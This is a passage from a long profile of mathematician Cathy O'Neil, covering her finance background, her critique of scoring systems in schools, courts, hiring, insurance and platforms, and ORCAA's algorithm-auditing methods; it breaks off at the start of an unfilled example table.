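# Cathy O'Neil on algorithmic harm, auditing and AI risk

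## From number theory and finance to criticism of data science

Cathy O'Neil (born 1972) is an American mathematician, data scientist and author. She is known for her widely read book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), which describes how scoring systems harm the people they score, and for auditing such systems through ORCAA, a firm she founded the same year. She is also known as a persistent sceptic about artificial intelligence who doubts both the industry's promises and the warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. All of this work grew out of a few years on Wall Street, where she came to believe that people with something to sell were using mathematics to stop others from asking questions.

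O'Neil earned a doctorate in number theory at Harvard, spent five years as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and became an assistant professor at Barnard College in New York. In an interview for Frontline's *The Financial Crisis* (2012), she said she had liked mathematics because an answer was either right or wrong. In 2007 she left for the hedge fund D.E. Shaw to work as a "quant", someone who looks for statistical patterns in market prices. Her colleagues there called the big, slow funds that hold ordinary people's pensions "dumb money". Rules require many of these funds to adjust their holdings near the end of a quarter, so a quant who anticipates the trades can make them first and skim off some of the value. While working on something similar, O'Neil decided that she was taking money out of strangers' retirements. She left the firm in 2009.

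Her next employer, RiskMetrics, sold risk software to banks and hedge funds. It sent its clients reports every day, and O'Neil began to wonder whether anyone read them, since something could break without a client noticing. She thought the big banks no longer had a reason to care because the government had bailed them out. In 2011 she left finance for internet companies, where she built models of what people would click on and buy. That year she also started a blog, mathbabe, to explain terms such as "seasonally adjusted" that hide a model from the reader, and joined Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement against the power of the banks. She helped run its Alternative Banking group. In SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On* (2026), she recalled that the group's members taught her to think about power and who usually suffers from bias. When she then told other data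 scientists that she was seeing the abuses of finance again, they told her to "shush".

So she took the argument to the public. In 2014 she launched the Lede Program, a data journalism course at Columbia University (Danaylov, 2019, *Cathy O'Neil on Weapons of Math Destruction*). She also appeared weekly on the podcast Slate Money and wrote columns for Bloomberg.

### Models, algorithms and proxies

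O'Neil uses a few technical words more broadly than engineers do, and her argument depends on these broader meanings. She defines a model as a simplified description of some part of the world that someone uses to predict or score, with or without a computer. Her favourite example is the family dinner. The inputs are the food in the kitchen, her time and energy, and what she knows of her children's tastes, and the output is a meal. Afterwards she adjusts the model based on how much everyone ate and how content they seem.

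In her TED talk, *The era of blind faith in big data must end*, O'Neil describes two choices she makes when modeling her family's meals. She chooses the data by not counting packets of ramen noodles as food, and she defines a meal as successful if her children eat vegetables. Her youngest son would define success as eating plenty of Nutella. Either definition would produce a workable model, but the family uses hers because she is in charge.

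If she writes the rules down so that her mother can cook for a week, the informal model becomes an algorithm. O'Neil uses that word for any fixed procedure that turns information about people into decisions. This includes both a questionnaire with points to add up and a neural network, a program that learns its own rules from large amounts of data. She told the Los Angeles Times (2016) that she wants algorithms to be "formal versions of conversations that have already taken place", so that people settle the moral question before anyone writes the code.

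A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly. If a parent treats an empty plate as a proxy for a satisfied child, a child who knows this can feed the beans to the dog. O'Neil argues that baseball statisticians seldom need proxies because they have data on the balls, strikes and hits themselves. A lender has no such record of whether a stranger will repay and may use the stranger's postcode instead. Whoever picks the proxy decides what counts as relevant and leaves out everything else about the person.

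### Two lessons from the credit crisis

Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, who relied on rating agencies such as Moody's to grade the risk. To assign the top grade, AAA, an agency had to estimate how often the underlying loans would default, but the newest kinds of loan, some of them made to borrowers with no income and no job, had no history. O'Neil (2013) explains in *On Being a Data Skeptic* that the modellers therefore used the record of older, better mortgages as a proxy. The agencies also described their models to the banks assembling the securities, which had every reason to game them, while investors could not see how the models worked. O'Neil writes that mathematics has a "sanitizing effect", meaning that people treat a conclusion as objective once a model supports it, however weak the proxy used in the model.

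Her other lesson concerns the numbers that banks use to report their own risk. The best known is value at risk, or VaR, which reduces the risk in a whole portfolio to one dollar figure. It is the smallest amount that the portfolio's loss over a given period has at least a chosen probability, such as 99 percent, of not exceeding. In an example from The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009), a weekly VaR of $50 million means a 99 percent chance of losing no more than that in the coming week. The figure does not reflect how much the bank might lose in the remaining 1 percent of weeks, as the Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* points out.

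A trader can exploit this gap. A position that loses $60 million in two weeks out of a hundred and, leaving gains aside, nothing in the others has a VaR of $60 million. If the trader swaps it for one that loses $240 million in one week out of two hundred, the average loss is still $1.2 million a week. But the chance of any loss has fallen to 0.5 percent, below the 1 percent cut-off, so VaR drops to zero. The trader now appears to be running no risk, even though the worst possible loss is four times as large.

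In January 2012, O'Neil joined a call with eleven staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the Volcker Rule, which was to stop deposit-taking banks from speculating on their own account. Regulators drafting the rule were considering monitoring each bank's risk numbers for large swings, and she objected that a bank could make those numbers as small as it liked. By her account to Frontline, the staff replied that they would love her to suggest better wording. She did not name VaR in that account, but banks can manipulate VaR in the same way. VaR can also mislead when no one is cheating. O'Neil (2013) points out in *Black-Scholes and the normal distribution* that when banks apply VaR to options, they still assume that the underlying risks follow a normal distribution, in which extreme events are very rare.

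O'Neil did not discover any of this. Bookstaber (2009), a veteran of risk management, had testified to Congress about the misuse of VaR and its weakness as a measure of crisis risk. The loophole can also be fixed by using a different measure, expected shortfall, which averages the losses in the worst 1 percent of cases. In the example above, expected shortfall would double from $60 million to $120 million, while VaR would fall to zero. O'Neil added a question about motive, asking who gains if a better formula is available and everyone keeps using the worse one.

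### The quarrel with Nate Silver

She pressed that question hardest against Nate Silver, the statistician known for forecasting American elections. Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) is about why predictions fail, and its first chapter closes with four economic failures: the housing bubble, the AAA ratings, the banks' excessive borrowing, and economists' forecasts of a quick recovery. In O'Neil's reading, Silver attributes these to modelling errors by overconfident people who made bad assumptions, and he thinks better statistical habits, particularly revising estimates as evidence arrives, would have helped.

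O'Neil (2012), in *Nate Silver confuses cause and effect, ends up defending corruption*, answers that all four models succeeded for the insiders. The bankers who sold the mortgages kept their bonuses. Borrowing raised the risk and, in good years, the pay. Economists who predict recovery are partly trying to bring it about by raising confidence. Silver, she argues, assumes that a modeller's only goal is accuracy because that is true of poker and baseball, where he learned his trade. In finance, a corrupt system produced the bad models, and a few good mathematicians could not repair that system. She argues similarly about medical research, where Silver recommends changing statistical methods. Researchers need publications and drug companies need sales, so the field would produce false positives under any method.

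The disagreement is narrower than her title suggests. One reader replied under the post that Silver's chapter on weather describes a clear case of bad incentives, in which the Weather Channel overstates the chance of rain because viewers get angry when it rains without warning. The same reader noted that Silver also reports that economists forecast better when they are anonymous. Silver plainly knows that incentives distort predictions. He and O'Neil disagree about how much of the financial crisis incentives explain, and therefore about whether to reform the statistics or the pay and the law.

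Another commenter asked why, if insiders knew the models were false, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns went under and Lehman's chief executive lost around a billion dollars. O'Neil does not really answer this. Part of the answer is that bankers can keep their bonuses after their bank fails, but this fits fraud no better than it fits people who were wrong and had no reason to check. The best reconciliation seems to be one offered in a later comment, that managers who want the money to keep flowing will hire analysts who believe the story and avoid those who might investigate it. Each analyst may then be sincere, but the error survives because it is profitable.

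O'Neil's own writing leans toward this view when she is less angry. She says that most of the medical researchers are honestly trying their best, and that their intentions hardly matter. In *On Being a Data Skeptic*, eight months after the attack on Silver, she allows that much of the housing crisis can arguably be traced to poor models of house prices and mortgage derivatives, which restores some of the causal role she had denied the mathematics. Her claim that nobody corrects a profitable mistake needs much less evidence than her claim of outright criminality, which depends on what particular people knew. It is also the one she could apply to software for hiring or policing, where few people suspect a plot.

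She also proposed a test based on whether the modeller loses money when a prediction is wrong. If so, as with a day trader, people can expect an honest attempt at accuracy. If the outcome does not affect the modeller's income, they should look inside the model themselves. The test is useful for judging error but not harm. At D.E. Shaw, where she worked, the quants had every reason to predict the pension funds' trades correctly, and the better they did it, the more the pensioners lost.

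### Appeals to her own profession

When O'Neil first proposed a book attacking data science, her agent asked why she should be the one to write it. She responded by writing *Doing Data Science* (2013) with Rachel Schutt. The book grew out of an introductory course at Columbia in which working data scientists described their jobs. O'Neil had blogged about the course as it ran. She has since called the book a calling card, though she also wanted to know whether data science was more than statistics under another name.

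*On Being a Data Skeptic*, from the same year, is the fullest early statement of her position, and it is milder than her reputation suggests. She distinguishes sceptics, who test claims, from cynics, who dismiss them, and spends a good part of the essay on people who trust data too little, pointing out that spam filters work. She advises modellers to name their proxies, report their uncertainty and plan for gaming. Managers, she says, should ask what goes into a model, what comes out and how anyone checks it against reality, and if the explanation takes a doctorate in mathematics, someone is hiding something. She had already argued, in *We're not just predicting the future, we're causing the future* (2012), that evaluating a model properly requires asking how people will game it and how that will affect everything around it. In the harshest passage of *On Being a Data Skeptic*, she tells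 her colleagues that nearly every model has a predator and a prey, and that the modeller is nearly always the predator.

She also wanted data scientists to commit to ethical standards. After the crisis, two quants, Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott, had written an oath for people who build financial models; JRaviLab's *Modeler's Hippocratic Oath* reproduces the text. Those who take it promise to state their assumptions and not to give users "false comfort" about a model's accuracy. In a February 2016 article quoted in *The Ethical Data Scientist* (Durusau, 2016), O'Neil praised the oath and held that an ethical data scientist should try to improve the world instead of repeating it. After news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited Facebook users' data, she argued for something stronger in an interview titled *To work for society, data scientists need a hippocratic oath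 with teeth*. A promise without enforcement fits badly with what she had told Silver, because if incentives overpower good intentions, an oath will change little unless breaking it carries a penalty.

O'Neil's appeal to universities went less well. In a November 2017 opinion piece for The New York Times, *The Ivory Tower Can't Keep Ignoring Tech*, she accused academics of being "asleep at the wheel" while lobbyists taught lawmakers about algorithms. She granted that scholars lack access to companies' data and that companies hire away the best of them. But she also wrote that there was "essentially no distinct field of academic study" devoted to the problem, and called for a new institute to train engineers in ethics, bring lawyers and policymakers together with data scientists, and rethink the rules for experiments on people.

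Scholars who had spent years on the subject were annoyed. Chopra (2017), in *Contra Cathy O'Neil, The 'Ivory Tower' Does Not 'Ignore Tech'*, pointed to science and technology studies, a discipline that studies technology's place in society, and to legal scholars such as Frank Pasquale and Danielle Citron. Ed Hackett, who edited a journal in that discipline, told her on her blog that the journal had been publishing for 45 years and had already run a special issue on algorithms. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge made a similar complaint in a letter to the newspaper, *The Study of Technology* (2017). The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian thought her alarmed tone could breed defeatism and needless hostility to science, according to Boise State University's *Awake on the Autobahn* (2018).

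Computing researchers gave the most specific reply. In *CCC Responds to New York Times Article*, Mynatt, Zorn and colleagues (2017) cited differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what anyone can learn about one person from statistics about a group, which Apple and Google had used. They also described work on defining fairness, such as requiring that an algorithm reject qualified members of a protected group no more often than other qualified people. This research did address her question, but the finished success they cited concerned privacy, and they described the fairness work as early.

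In *Op-Ed in the NY Times*, the blog thread where many of these scholars wrote to her, O'Neil (2017) said she regretted leaving out their work and that her main target had been administrations that sideline it. The op-ed partly supports her defence, since it complains about tenure posts and about data science institutes chasing money. But "asleep at the wheel" was a charge against academics, and the sentence about there being no field was wrong. She gave a better account in 2013, when she wrote that the academics she had met at a conference that year were thinking about the right things, and that the problem was their distance from the people who built the models.

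## How scoring systems do harm

In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil turned from banks to the scores that schools, courts and employers give to ordinary people. She describes much the same sequence in one field after another. An institution picks a goal, such as better teaching, and a proxy for it, such as test results. It builds or buys a score based on the proxy and keeps the formula secret, so people who score badly cannot challenge it. It applies the score to thousands or millions of people and never checks whether it wrongly turned any of them away. The decisions then change people's lives in ways that make the score look right.

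### What counts as a weapon

O'Neil calls such a system a weapon of math destruction, or WMD. To qualify, it must be opaque, have scale and do damage. A system is opaque if the people it scores cannot see how it works or do not know that it exists. It has scale if it can spread until it governs a large part of life, as the credit score did once landlords and employers adopted it. It does damage if it works against the interests of the people it scores. Most algorithms are not WMDs. In On the Media's *Biased Algorithms, Biased World*, O'Neil gives the example of a stock-market model she might build in her basement that nobody would use.

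O'Neil applies the tests loosely. She counts some systems that are still small because they look ready to grow, and she counts a prison questionnaire as opaque even where prisoners can see their scores, since they cannot see how their answers produced them. She also doesn't subtract the benefits when some people get cheap loans or shorter sentences from a WMD, because she thinks it is enough that so many others suffer. The label therefore identifies systems that deserve scrutiny, but it isn't enough to decide whether to abolish one, because the method the system replaced may have hurt more people.

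In the book, O'Neil also writes, "Models are opinions embedded in mathematics." Her 2017 TED talk made famous a slightly different version, "Algorithms Are Opinions Embedded in Code", which Naked Capitalism's *Data Scientist Cathy O’Neil* (2017) used as a headline. The opinions lie in the two choices from her family-dinner example, what data to use and what to call success, rather than in the arithmetic.

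Her best illustration is the college ranking in the magazine U.S. News & World Report, which she calls essentially the first WMD. When law schools began to leave the ranking, the magazine offered to give less weight to reputation and more to students' public service. The deans also wanted credit for diversity, financial aid and loan forgiveness. She observed on mathbabe that these are competing opinions about what makes a school good, and that calculation cannot settle which is right. Parents trusted the ranking anyway, so colleges gamed it. They invited applications from teenagers they expected to reject, because rejecting more people made them look more exclusive. The formula ignored tuition fees, so a college could raise them without falling in the ranking.

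### Feedback loops

A model improves only if someone records its mistakes. A baseball club that passes on a player can watch him succeed for another team and adjust its model. An employer notices when a new hire fails but, as O'Neil told On the Media, never sees the good workers the software filtered out. Feedback loops make the problem worse, because the model's decisions produce the data that later seem to confirm it.

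In a hypothetical example from policing, two districts have equal crime, but police have recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. Each day the department sends its patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the patrol logs 10 more. After ten days the records are 160 to 40. The first district's share has risen from 60 to 80 percent, and every patrol has seemed to confirm the forecast that it has more crime. If the department instead divided patrols in proportion to past records, the districts would log 6 and 4 offences a day and end at 120 to 80. The first district's share would stay at 60 percent, so the error would neither grow nor shrink. With equal patrols the records would reach 110 to 90, which is closer to the true even split.

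Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this effect in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016) by running the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing product, on drug offences recorded by police in Oakland, California. It would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts concentrated further on the same places. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues proved mathematically why such a loop arises and showed how to break it by giving less weight to offences that officers discover in heavily patrolled areas. Their co-author Suresh Venkatasubramanian had complained about O'Neil's alarmed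 tone.

Both studies relied on simulation. A field experiment in Los Angeles was more reassuring. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared days when officers followed the algorithm with days when they followed human analysts, and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the result. But the type of crime is also a good reason for the result to differ from the simulations. The Los Angeles forecasts covered burglary and car theft, which victims usually report themselves, whereas police mostly learn of drug offences by looking for them. O'Neil's loop is a serious danger when police records come from patrols, but less so when they come from public reports.

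### The teachers of Washington, D.C.

The book opens with the public schools of Washington, D.C., whose head, Michelle Rhee, introduced a teacher assessment called IMPACT in 2009. For some teachers, half of the result came from a value-added model, which is meant to isolate how much a teacher contributed to pupils' progress. The model predicts each pupil's test score from earlier scores and from circumstances such as poverty or a learning disability. The teacher's value added is, roughly, the average gap between the pupils' actual and predicted scores.

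O'Neil thinks a class of 25 or 30 is far too small to judge a teacher by. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that influences outside the teacher's control give individual students' scores a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 15 points. In the average for a class of 25, the standard deviation of this noise falls to 15/√25, or 3 points. If the real differences between teachers also have a standard deviation of 3 points, half of the variance in their value-added scores is noise. The same teachers' scores in two successive years would then have a correlation of only 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

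In her TED talk, O'Neil showed a chart of value-added scores for teachers in New York. Gary Rubinstein, a mathematics teacher, had found 665 teachers with two scores, for instance because they taught the same subject to two grades. Each teacher's two scores hardly matched. O'Neil told SuperDataScience in 2026 that the model was more or less a "random number generator".

At the end of the 2010–11 school year, Washington fired 206 teachers for low IMPACT scores. One was Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher praised by her principal and her pupils' parents. Many of her pupils had come from a school where 29 percent had tested as advanced readers, five times the district average, yet some of them struggled with simple sentences. Journalists later found suspicious numbers of erased answers at 41 district schools, including the one those pupils had come from. If teachers there had corrected their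 pupils' answers, Wysocki's class had started the year with inflated scores, and normal progress would have looked like decline. A district official conceded that the erasures were "suggestive" but said that Wysocki had been treated fairly. O'Neil objects that the district could fire a teacher because she was probably bad at her job, but demanded near-proof when she challenged the decision. Within days of her firing, Wysocki had a job at a school in a wealthy Virginia suburb.

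An analyst who had built the model at Mathematica, the research firm that Washington hired, accused O'Neil of hype. Only about 20 percent of the city's teachers received value-added scores, and the district later cut the scores' weight from 50 to 35 percent. Classroom observations were a check on the scores, and Mathematica had published five technical reports and similar program code. These facts refute O'Neil's claim that the model was a closely guarded corporate secret, but they do less to answer Wysocki's case. When her colleague Sarah Bax pressed for an explanation, the district told Bax to wait for a forthcoming report. The observers' praise conflicted with Wysocki's score, but the district fired Wysocki anyway. Comparing observations with scores may reveal that a model is failing overall without helping anyone it has misjudged.

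The best evidence against calling value-added scores a "random number generator" comes from *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2014), in which Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff linked school records to tax records for more than a million children. When a teacher with high value added moved to a new school, scores in the grade that teacher took over rose about as much as the model predicted. Pupils of such teachers were also more likely to attend college and later earned more. But a score can be informative on average and still be badly wrong about one person. The economists also studied scores from a time when teachers had little reason to manipulate the tests, and they warned that the measure might become less reliable once jobs depended on it, as the erasures in Washington suggest it did.

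In a 2014 statement on value-added models, the American Statistical Association said that most studies attribute between 1 and 14 percent of the variation in test scores to teachers. It cautioned that ranking teachers by their value-added scores could make schools worse. O'Neil's case against firing people largely on such a score therefore still holds, even though her description of the score is inaccurate.

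### Risk scores and the judges they advise

Courts use recidivism scores to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. O'Neil concentrates on the LSI–R, a questionnaire used in at least 24 American states when she wrote. It asks about previous convictions, the person's first contact with the police, and whether friends or relatives have criminal records. The answers to the last two depend heavily on where someone grew up. In New York City, Black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 made up 4.7 percent of the population but 40.6 percent of police stops, and more than nine in ten of the people stopped were innocent. A high score can lead to a longer sentence, which makes it harder to find work afterwards, and if the person then reoffends, the model's prediction is counted as correct. O'Neil objects to sentencing people for circumstances that a judge would not let a prosecutor mention, but she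 does not object to states using the score only to choose prisoners for rehabilitation programmes.

This objection applies even to accurate scores. In a talk reported in the Shorenstein Center's *Cathy O’Neil—Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), O'Neil said that many risk scores are "pretty accurate", but only because policing is racist. The scores predict rearrest, and police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same behaviour.

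Even without that problem, definitions of fairness can conflict. Journalists who investigated one such score told Data Stories that, among people who did not reoffend within two years, African Americans were twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. This violates what a speaker on a UVA Law panel called error rate balance. Another standard, equal predictive accuracy, requires that a given score correspond to the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

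A tool can meet the second standard and fail the first. In another invented example, 60 percent of people with a high score reoffend, as do 20 percent of people with a low score, whatever their group. If 40 of 100 people reoffend in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, the tool must rate 50 people in group A and 25 in group B as high risk. Of those, 20 in group A and 10 in group B do not reoffend. A high score therefore goes to 20 of the 60 people in group A who do not reoffend, or one in three, but to only 10 of the 70 in group B, or one in seven. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and that decision is another opinion embedded in the mathematics.

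The usual objection to O'Neil is that human judges may be worse. She discussed recidivism scores with the economist Russ Roberts on his podcast EconTalk. According to Econlib (2016), the scores disturbed them both, but they disagreed about merit pay for teachers and commercial uses of data. A reader asked in a comment on the episode what they would rather use for parole decisions. O'Neil grants that risk models make sentencing more consistent and less dependent on a judge's mood.

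Research supports this objection. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated that an algorithm making New York's bail decisions could cut crime by up to 25 percent without jailing more people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that only 10 percent of judges beat an algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. But Chicago Booth Review's *Who Is Most Likely to Commit Another Crime?* describes a study in which COMPAS, a widely used risk tool, was right about 65 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for people recruited online who had no expertise in criminal justice.

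In 2026, a SuperDataScience listener asked whether people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. O'Neil called it a fair question and said institutions should run the human method and the algorithm in parallel and compare them before switching. She thinks school districts skipped this step with value-added scores because they could not agree on what good teaching was. This proposal improves on the book's damage test, which has no baseline. The trial would also have to include the people who use the score. Ipse Dixit's *Megan Stevenson on Algorithmic Risk Assessment* describes her finding with Jennifer Doleac that judges in Virginia often departed from a risk tool's advice, especially for young defendants. A tool that does well when tested without judges may therefore change sentences in ways its designers did not expect.

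### Jobs, credit, insurance and votes

Hiring software is often trained on a company's past employment records. If it treats long service, promotions and raises as signs of a good employee, it will favour the kinds of people the company has welcomed and promoted before. O'Neil told the Shorenstein Center audience that 66 percent of applicants for minimum-wage work must take a personality test to get an interview, and that some of these tests screen out people with mental health problems. An applicant who fails at one company may fail everywhere if the others use the same test, whereas a prejudiced manager can block only one job.

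Shift-scheduling software harms workers even when it predicts demand very well. It matches staffing to the expected number of customers, so a worker may close a shop late at night, open it the next morning (known as "clopening"), and have no shifts the following week. O'Neil told On the Media about a research paper describing a setting that would keep every employee below the hours needed for benefits. Starbucks promised to reform its schedules after bad publicity, but its managers still had strong incentives to cut labour costs and changed little. Better data would not help these workers, because the employer has chosen a goal that conflicts with theirs.

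Credit scores often start to do harm when they are used for purposes other than lending. Some employers check applicants' credit on the theory that people who pay bills promptly will also be reliable at work. Someone who falls behind on bills after an illness may then be unable to find a job, which damages the score further. O'Neil is more favourable to lenders' use of credit scores, since the scores reflect a person's own borrowing and the law lets people check their records for errors. She worries more about "e-scores", which marketers assemble from data such as browsing history and location, and which people have little chance to inspect.

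Car insurers use credit records too. The book cites a Consumer Reports investigation in Florida, where drivers with clean driving records and poor credit paid on average $1,552 more than drivers with excellent credit and a drunk driving conviction. Insurers can point to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2007 conclusion that credit-based scores predict claims. O'Neil objects that a careful driver still pays more for being poor, and the higher premium leaves less money for other bills.

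In microtargeting, political campaigns score voters on how likely they are to vote, donate or change their minds, and send each group a different message. A candidate can stress one promise to one household and nearly the opposite to the neighbours, and neither will know. The main harm is that voters no longer have a common set of claims to argue about, which is harder to measure than a lost job.

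### Platforms, shame and prices

The book's chapter on civic life also covers experiments that Facebook ran on its users. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, the company showed about 61 million people a reminder to vote, usually with pictures of friends who had voted. Researchers estimated that the reminder produced 340,000 extra votes. O'Neil saw that Facebook could also raise turnout for one side only. But she declined to call its algorithms political WMDs yet, because she had no evidence that the company was using them to cause harm.

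Two months after the book appeared, Donald Trump won the presidency, and many critics argued that Facebook's feed, designed to hold attention, had spread falsehoods and swung the result. No one ran an experiment in 2016 that could test this, but later trials offer some evidence. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent less time on the platforms but showed no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, the opposite of what the critics would predict. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta, which owns both platforms, had temporarily changed its normal algorithm during part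 of the study.

A more targeted change did have an effect. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts on X during the 2024 campaign. Showing people fewer hostile partisan posts for about ten days warmed their feelings towards the other party by roughly two points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more had the opposite effect. Feeds can evidently influence how people feel about opponents, but the study doesn't show that Facebook's feed decided an election.

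O'Neil returned to platforms in *The Shame Machine* (2022), a book about businesses that profit from humiliation. Older businesses shame customers directly and then sell them a remedy, as when a skin-cream advertisement tells women that wrinkles are a defect. Social media companies, she explained to SuperDataScience, leave the shaming to their users. People attack one another and stay to watch, and the platform sells advertising, including for those same remedies. She does not oppose all shame, and credits it with helping to end apartheid in South Africa. Her test is "voice and choice", meaning that shaming is legitimate only if the target could have acted differently and has a chance to respond. Shaming a politician usually passes this test, while shaming a stranger in a two-second video often does not. Her theory fits the evidence that outrage spreads easily. William Brady and colleagues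 found in 2017 that each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet raised its spread by about 20 percent. This does not show that the companies designed their platforms for shame, but O'Neil's argument does not require that, since a system that rewards attention will also reward shaming.

Most recently, O'Neil (2026) extended the argument to prices in *AI will rip off consumers unless they fight back*. She recalls a great-uncle who drove around in snowstorms offering to rescue stranded motorists and charged each one as much as he thought they would pay. She calls this "siege pricing" and fears that online sellers can now do it to everyone. They would take the consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most a buyer would pay and what the buyer actually pays. Someone willing to pay $100 for a chair priced at $60 has a surplus of $40. A seller who can infer the $100 from the buyer's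 laptop, postcode and purchase history can charge that much and take the whole surplus.

The column gives stronger evidence that sellers could charge each customer what they can bear than that they do. A Federal Trade Commission study found intermediaries offering retailers tools for doing so. Instacart, an online grocer, charged different prices for the same items at the same shops at the same time, but said this came from a randomised experiment, since ended. A randomised experiment does not tailor prices to each customer. When O'Neil and a friend searched Amazon for a beanbag chair, her first result cost $188 and her friend's $88, but these were separate listings of similar chairs. O'Neil found the cheaper one only by scrolling well past her first page of results, and would not have known it existed if her friend had not told her. She accepts that individual pricing could in principle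 help poor people by offering them lower prices, but she expects the reverse in practice, because someone who types "I need a loan fast" into a search engine has told lenders when to charge the most.

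## How O'Neil audits algorithms and wants them regulated

A customer or job applicant, like O'Neil shopping for her beanbag chair, sees one price or one rejection and rarely finds out how the company treated anyone else. The company's records usually contain that information, and O'Neil needs access to them for her audits.

### From a payday lender to ORCAA

She learned how much such records can reveal while she was writing *Weapons of Math Destruction* and supporting herself as a consultant. The attorney general of Illinois was pursuing a payday lender, a company that makes small, expensive loans to people short of cash, over insurance that borrowers had to buy. O'Neil told SuperDataScience that the lender's employees seemed to forget how the business worked once lawyers questioned them under oath. She could reconstruct it from the loan data. Illinois capped interest at about 36 percent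 a year, but with the compulsory insurance the loans cost more than 500 percent, and she could show that the insurance never functioned as insurance. She presented her measure of the harm to the judge in one graph. The lender settled, and she helped work out what it owed its customers.

The lender simply followed rules and used no sophisticated algorithm, but O'Neil says that even when she audits software she is "really auditing bureaucracies". She was frustrated that the measure that had persuaded the judge was of no further use after the case, and she thought every lender should have to publish the same figure each quarter.

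In October 2016, a month after the book came out, she founded O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, or ORCAA. She expected employers to worry that their hiring software broke anti-discrimination law and to pay her to check it, but few did. Companies' lawyers told her that if she found a problem they could not fix, they would lose "plausible deniability". She told The Markup that this was the most common reason she did not get a job (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021).

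Optum, a health-care company, turned her down soon after she started. By her account, one of its algorithms later became a standard example of racial bias. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) recounts the 2019 study that exposed such a system. American hospitals used it to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a proxy for medical need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A more accurate measure of need would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

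### For whom could this fail?

O'Neil described her auditing method to American senators in *Dealing with High Impact AI* (2023). The auditor first chooses a use case, which is one system that particular people use for a particular decision. The same software can need quite different audits depending on its use. In *Auditing as policy* (2023), a note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), she gives the example of a diabetes risk score, which a doctor might use to keep a patient well and an employer might use as a pretext for not hiring someone.

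The auditor then asks, "For whom could this fail?" A company that has deployed an algorithm already knows that it works for the company, perhaps because it saves money. ORCAA therefore interviews the other people it affects, known as stakeholders, and enters their worries in an Ethical Matrix. The bioethicist Ben Mepham devised the original matrix for decisions about food and farming, and O'Neil and the philosopher Hanna Gunn adapted it for algorithms. A small one for a hiring tool might look like this:

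| | Inaccurate scores | Differences between groups | Format of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicants** | Qualified people lose the job | **Women or minorities fail more often** | **A speech disorder lowers the score** |
| **Employer** | Weak hires | Discrimination lawsuit | Good candidates give up |
| **Software vendor** | Clients leave | Must withdraw the product | Complaints and bad publicity |

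The auditor and the client discuss which cells are most urgent (ORCAA uses colours, and the table above uses bold) and how to measure them. O'Neil told McGarrity and Moolla, in *Cathy O'Neil, Algorithm Auditor, Author of WMathD*, that statistics are the smallest part of her job.

An auditor has to choose how to measure bias. Suppose a hiring tool gives each applicant a score from 1 to 100, sorts applicants into three tiers, and leaves managers to decide whom to interview. To check for bias against women, an auditor could compare average scores, the share of women and men in each tier, or the share who get interviews. O'Neil would run several such tests, since managers may ignore small differences in scores or add a bias of their own. If the company has not recorded applicants' race, the auditor has to infer it from names and addresses, which produces some errors.

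Each measure then gets a limit, such as the largest acceptable gap in interview rates. O'Neil compares the result to an aircraft cockpit, in which each measure is a dial and each limit a redline. Inspectors check a plane before it flies, but the pilot still needs instruments in the air because conditions change. Her model for this is Meta's settlement with the US Department of Justice over bias in who saw housing advertisements. According to ORCAA's slides for a California Assembly committee, *Algorithm Audits* (2025), Meta had to compare the people eligible to see an advertisement with those who actually saw it, and meet targets that tightened over time, under an independent monitor.

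O'Neil's auditing method suits narrow systems best. She told the OECD that nobody can comprehensively audit ChatGPT or Facebook's newsfeed, because they have too many uses and users. She would instead audit them for one serious danger at a time, such as eating disorders among teenagers on social media. Such an audit can only find harms that someone thought to look for.

### When is a difference fair?

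Most auditors eventually have to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable, and why. ORCAA uses a method called Explainable Fairness, in which the auditor picks an outcome, compares it across groups, and asks whether a legitimate factor explains any gap. If the parties agree on one, the auditor controls for it and measures the gap again. O'Neil gave the senators the example of a student lender whose average interest rates differ by less than one percentage point across racial groups after controlling for credit scores.

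To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lender sorts borrowers into a high and a low credit band:

| | High band | Low band | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
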